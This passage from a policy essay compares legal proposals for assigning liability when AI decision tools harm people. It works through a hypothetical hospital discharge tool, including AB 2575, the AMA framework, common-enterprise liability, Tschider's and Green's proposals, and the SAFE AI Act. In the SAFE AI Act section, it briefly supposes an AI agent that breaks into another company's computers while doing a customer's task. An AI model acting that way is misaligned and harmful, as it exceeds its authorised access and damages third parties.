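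According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the framework also targets indemnification clauses in developers' contracts. AB 2575 did not change these clauses. A court could therefore have ordered the developer to pay the hip patient $320,000, and the hospital could then have had to reimburse the developer under such a clause. The patient would have her money, but the developer would have no more reason than before to include the nursing notes.

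Developers can reply that banning the clauses would only raise their fees, since somebody has to pay for the risk. The contract might make little difference to safety if hospitals understood the risk and could choose freely among products, because a hospital that bore the losses would pay more for a safer tool. Neither condition holds very well. Hospitals often lack the information to judge a tool, and California Assembly cites 2023 survey data showing that 79 percent of American hospitals with predictive models used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Replacing that company to get a better liability clause would be a huge undertaking.

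Physicians' groups favour different laws. The California Medical Association opposed AB 2575 even though it would have made it easier to sue developers. Unlike the AMA's proposal, the bill gave physicians no immunity, and it would have imposed duties on practices that physicians own.

### Treating everyone involved as one enterprise

All these rules still require the patient to work out who made the mistake. The law professor David Vladeck proposed a way to avoid this problem for driverless cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). If a car crashes and nobody can explain why, the companies that built the car and its components would be jointly liable as a "common enterprise". The idea comes from consumer-protection law, where American regulators can treat closely connected companies as a single business. In the *AMA Journal of Ethics* in 2019, Sullivan and Schweikart considered applying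 it to medical AI.

In the hip case, the enterprise would be the developer, the hospital and the physician. The patient would have to show that their joint discharge decision had wrongly injured her, but not whether the billing codes, the workload or the approval caused the injury. She could collect the full $500,000 from any of them. This would greatly help someone who has no access to the developer's records or the hospital's staffing plans. If the law also dropped the need to prove negligence, as Vladeck proposed for unexplained crashes, it would cover errors that nobody could have detected.

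Sharing losses would make careful participants pay for careless ones, and it can also weaken the incentive to prevent losses. In the earlier Hand formula example, the expected loss was $50 per recommendation, and the developer could prevent $40 of it by making the tool use nursing notes. If the three parties split all losses equally, this change would save the developer only $13.33. The developer would still make the change if it cost $2 per recommendation, but not if it cost $15, even though it would reduce the three parties' combined losses by $40.

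Leaving the physician out of the liability split would help. If the developer and the hospital alone shared the loss, the change would save the developer $20, so the developer would pay the $15 it costs. Leaving the physician out would also be fairer, since a salaried physician neither profits from the tool nor chose it.

Another solution is to let whoever pays the patient recover money from the other parties according to their fault. That brings back the expensive argument over who did what, but the patient no longer has to wait for the answer, and the companies that hold the evidence have to pay for it. The hospital could rightly object that it isn't really in business with a company that refuses to show it the model, but unlike the patient, it can at least decline to buy.

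### The humans outside the loop

Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) that people exercise control at every stage of making an AI product. They select the data, decide what the system should predict, train, test and tune it, and manage it after release. Yet negligence law, product liability and contractual limits on liability leave the companies that employ these people far removed from the harm. Tschider proposes a regulatory scheme that would shift liability from the human in the loop to the humans outside it.

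The discharge tool shows how much those people decide. One engineer chose billing codes over nursing notes. Another might have trained the model to predict when past patients went home rather than when they could manage stairs, even though discharge dates partly reflect when insurers stopped paying. A product manager decided that the tool's error rate was good enough to sell, and someone in customer support may have had to decide whether to warn all the other hospitals after one complained. The physician who approved day 17 didn't know about any of these decisions.

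Tschider's approach would shift the centre of the case from the physician's decision to the tool's design, which AB 2575 would not have done. AB 2575 would have stopped the developer from using the physician as a complete defence, but most of the evidence would still have been about the physician's eight minutes in front of a screen. Under Tschider's approach, it would mainly cover the months of design work. The approach could also help the hospital, since a business that licenses a defective tool may otherwise be unable to recover its own losses.

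Developers can object that design choices often look foolish only in hindsight. Nursing notes are untidy and vary between hospitals, so billing codes may have been a reasonable choice for a first version. Dozens of people outside the loop could also be involved, at a model supplier, a software company and a hospital that adjusted the tool, and each could blame the others. Liability for design should therefore depend on what the company knew or could have tested at the time. A record of the alternatives it considered would protect a company that chose carefully, but it would also encourage companies to write records for their defence in court.

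Like the engineers, the managers who set the physician's workload are outside the loop. If a rule moved all liability to the engineers, the hospital could keep giving the physician eight minutes per file.

### Evidence before an agency adopts a tool

Green proposes an alternative to human oversight that he calls institutional oversight, which takes place before anyone is hurt. In the first of its two stages, a government agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. In the second, the public must have a chance to review this justification, and the agency must get democratic approval before it can adopt the tool.

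The agency owes these duties to the public, so they affect developers only indirectly. An agency that can't explain a tool's errors can't justify buying it, so the developer has a reason to disclose those errors. Under these duties, Poland's job centres would have had to show that clerks could recognise a wrong profile before the government let them change it.

An agency that decides thousands of cases a month could spare the time for the necessary test. By the earlier estimates, it would need about 90 files with known errors and 750 without to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes and how often they change correct answers to wrong ones. At 24 minutes each, those 840 files would take 336 hours, or a little over four days for ten reviewers. Reviewers may be more careful during a test than in their ordinary work, so the agency should repeat it later without announcing which files are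 tests.

A more serious objection is that delay also harms people. If an agency has to spend a year justifying a good tool, officials keep making poor decisions that nobody has to justify. The answer is to compare the tool with current practice instead of with perfection, and to have officials decide the same test files unaided. Green's process also allows for the conclusion that no tool should make or inform a particular decision, however well it performs.

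Green wrote about governments, so the proposal would not cover the insurer, the hospital or the packer's warehouse. Legislators could extend the evidence requirement to private companies more easily than they could extend the public vote.

### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the whole human-machine system, including in private settings. The regulator would first decide what the reviewer is there to do, then set requirements for the tool, the reviewer and the reviewer's working conditions so that the reviewer can do it.

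Other industries have such rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators and also reviews the design of control rooms. A missing control room gauge contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Federal law limits how many hours train crews may work. A regulator could similarly require the discharge tool's screen to show recent nursing notes, limit the number of files per day, and make the developer and the hospital test whether physicians catch planted errors.

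This would close the gap in the FDA's exemption, which requires that physicians be able to review a recommendation but not that they do so. It also addresses review time, for which none of the American laws described earlier set a minimum. But it would be expensive. If a proper review takes 24 minutes, the insurer's sixty files a day would take 24 hours of work, or three physicians instead of one. Some deployers would stop using the tool, and others might let it approve care automatically and have physicians review only the denials, as California already allows insurers to do.

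Because every workplace is different, a developer that sells one tool to 500 hospitals would have 500 human-machine systems, and no regulator could examine them all. The regulator could instead have the developer test the tool in a few typical hospitals and state the conditions under which reviewers caught enough errors, such as 20 minutes per file and access to nursing notes. Each hospital would then have to provide those conditions or run its own test.

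This arrangement would also make blame easier to assign than it is under the EU's AI Act. If the hospital allowed only eight minutes, it would be at fault. If it allowed 20 and its physicians still missed most errors, the developer would have to explain why physicians had done so much better in its test.

### The SAFE AI Act and advice

A proposal in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers of the most advanced AI models directly liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI-policy publication Transformer. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

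As described, the provision would fit an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers while doing a task for a customer. The victim has no contract with the developer and may struggle to prove that any particular person was careless.

It fits the discharge tool poorly. The patient is probably a third party, but "day 17" is a recommendation that the hospital's physician acts on. It's also unclear whether the output was unintended, because the tool did what its engineers designed it to do with the data they chose. A model that compares billing codes is unlikely to count as frontier AI. The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive had a similar limit.

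A hospital might instead use an agent, built on a frontier model, that reads the record, writes the discharge order and books the ambulance. If the agent does all this alone, "action" seems the right word. If it pauses for a physician to click "approve", the developer could say that the physician acted. The draft could prevent that argument by defining an action to include a recommendation that the developer expects people to follow, or by adding a rule on failure to override like the one in AB 2575.

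Developers would object that they cannot foresee everything a customer does with a general-purpose model, particularly after the customer has modified it. The objection is stronger for advice than for actions, because someone can ask a model about almost anything and then act on the answer. A rule covering advice would need to be narrower, perhaps applying only to products sold for a specific use such as discharging patients.

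### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Compensation for the injured person | Incentive to prevent errors | Main cost | Effect on the supply of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2575's liability rule | Removes one defence; she must still prove fault or a defect | Modest, for developers and deployers | Some additional liability | Probably small |
| AMA framework | Insurance makes payment likelier, but she may lose her claim against the physician | Strong for developers and for hospitals that require a tool; weaker for physicians | Insurance premiums | Could exclude small developers |
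| Common enterprise | Full payment from any member | Weaker for each member if they share losses equally | Disputes over reimbursement | Hospitals may avoid unproven tools |
| Tschider's scheme | Better claims against the companies behind a tool | Strong for design choices | Records and expert evidence | Higher prices for risky tools |
| Green's institutional oversight | None by itself | Agencies must demand evidence before buying | Trials and public review | Fewer government tools, adopted later |
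| Regulating the whole system | None by itself | Strong for developers and deployers | Tests, regulators and reviewers' time | Slower launches; some tools no longer save money |
| SAFE AI Act's liability provision | Probably none for advice that a person approves | Strong for the makers of AI agents | Liability and insurance for frontier developers | Uncertain; greatest for general-purpose models |

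Liability works best for large, visible injuries. A patient who breaks a hip after a bad discharge knows that something went wrong, and $500,000 is enough to interest a lawyer. The packer who loses a few months' wages may never learn that a tool scored her, and suing its developer could cost more than she lost. In the résumé experiment, nobody could have seen the bias in the recommendations by looking at a single file. Testing tools before use and auditing them afterwards would do more to address harms like these than a better right to sue.

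The effect on supply is harder to predict. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several American vaccine makers to leave the market, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation fund financed by a tax on each dose. Decision-support tools are less essential than vaccines. Physicians can discharge patients without a discharge tool, for example. If a tool becomes unprofitable once its developer pays for the injuries it causes, its earlier profit depended on patients bearing those losses. The concern about supply is stronger for tools that prevent more harm than they cause, because patients are worse off if liability makes such a tool too expensive for a small hospital. A fund like the one for vaccines could compensate people injured by these tools and keep the tools on the market, but the tax would have to vary with each tool's safety record to reward safer design.

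Regulation can also limit developers' liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks most state-law claims that the approved device was unsafe. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that leaves more of those claims available. If Congress required federal approval of whole human-machine systems without expressly preserving patients' right to sue, the developer of an approved system might owe the hip patient nothing.
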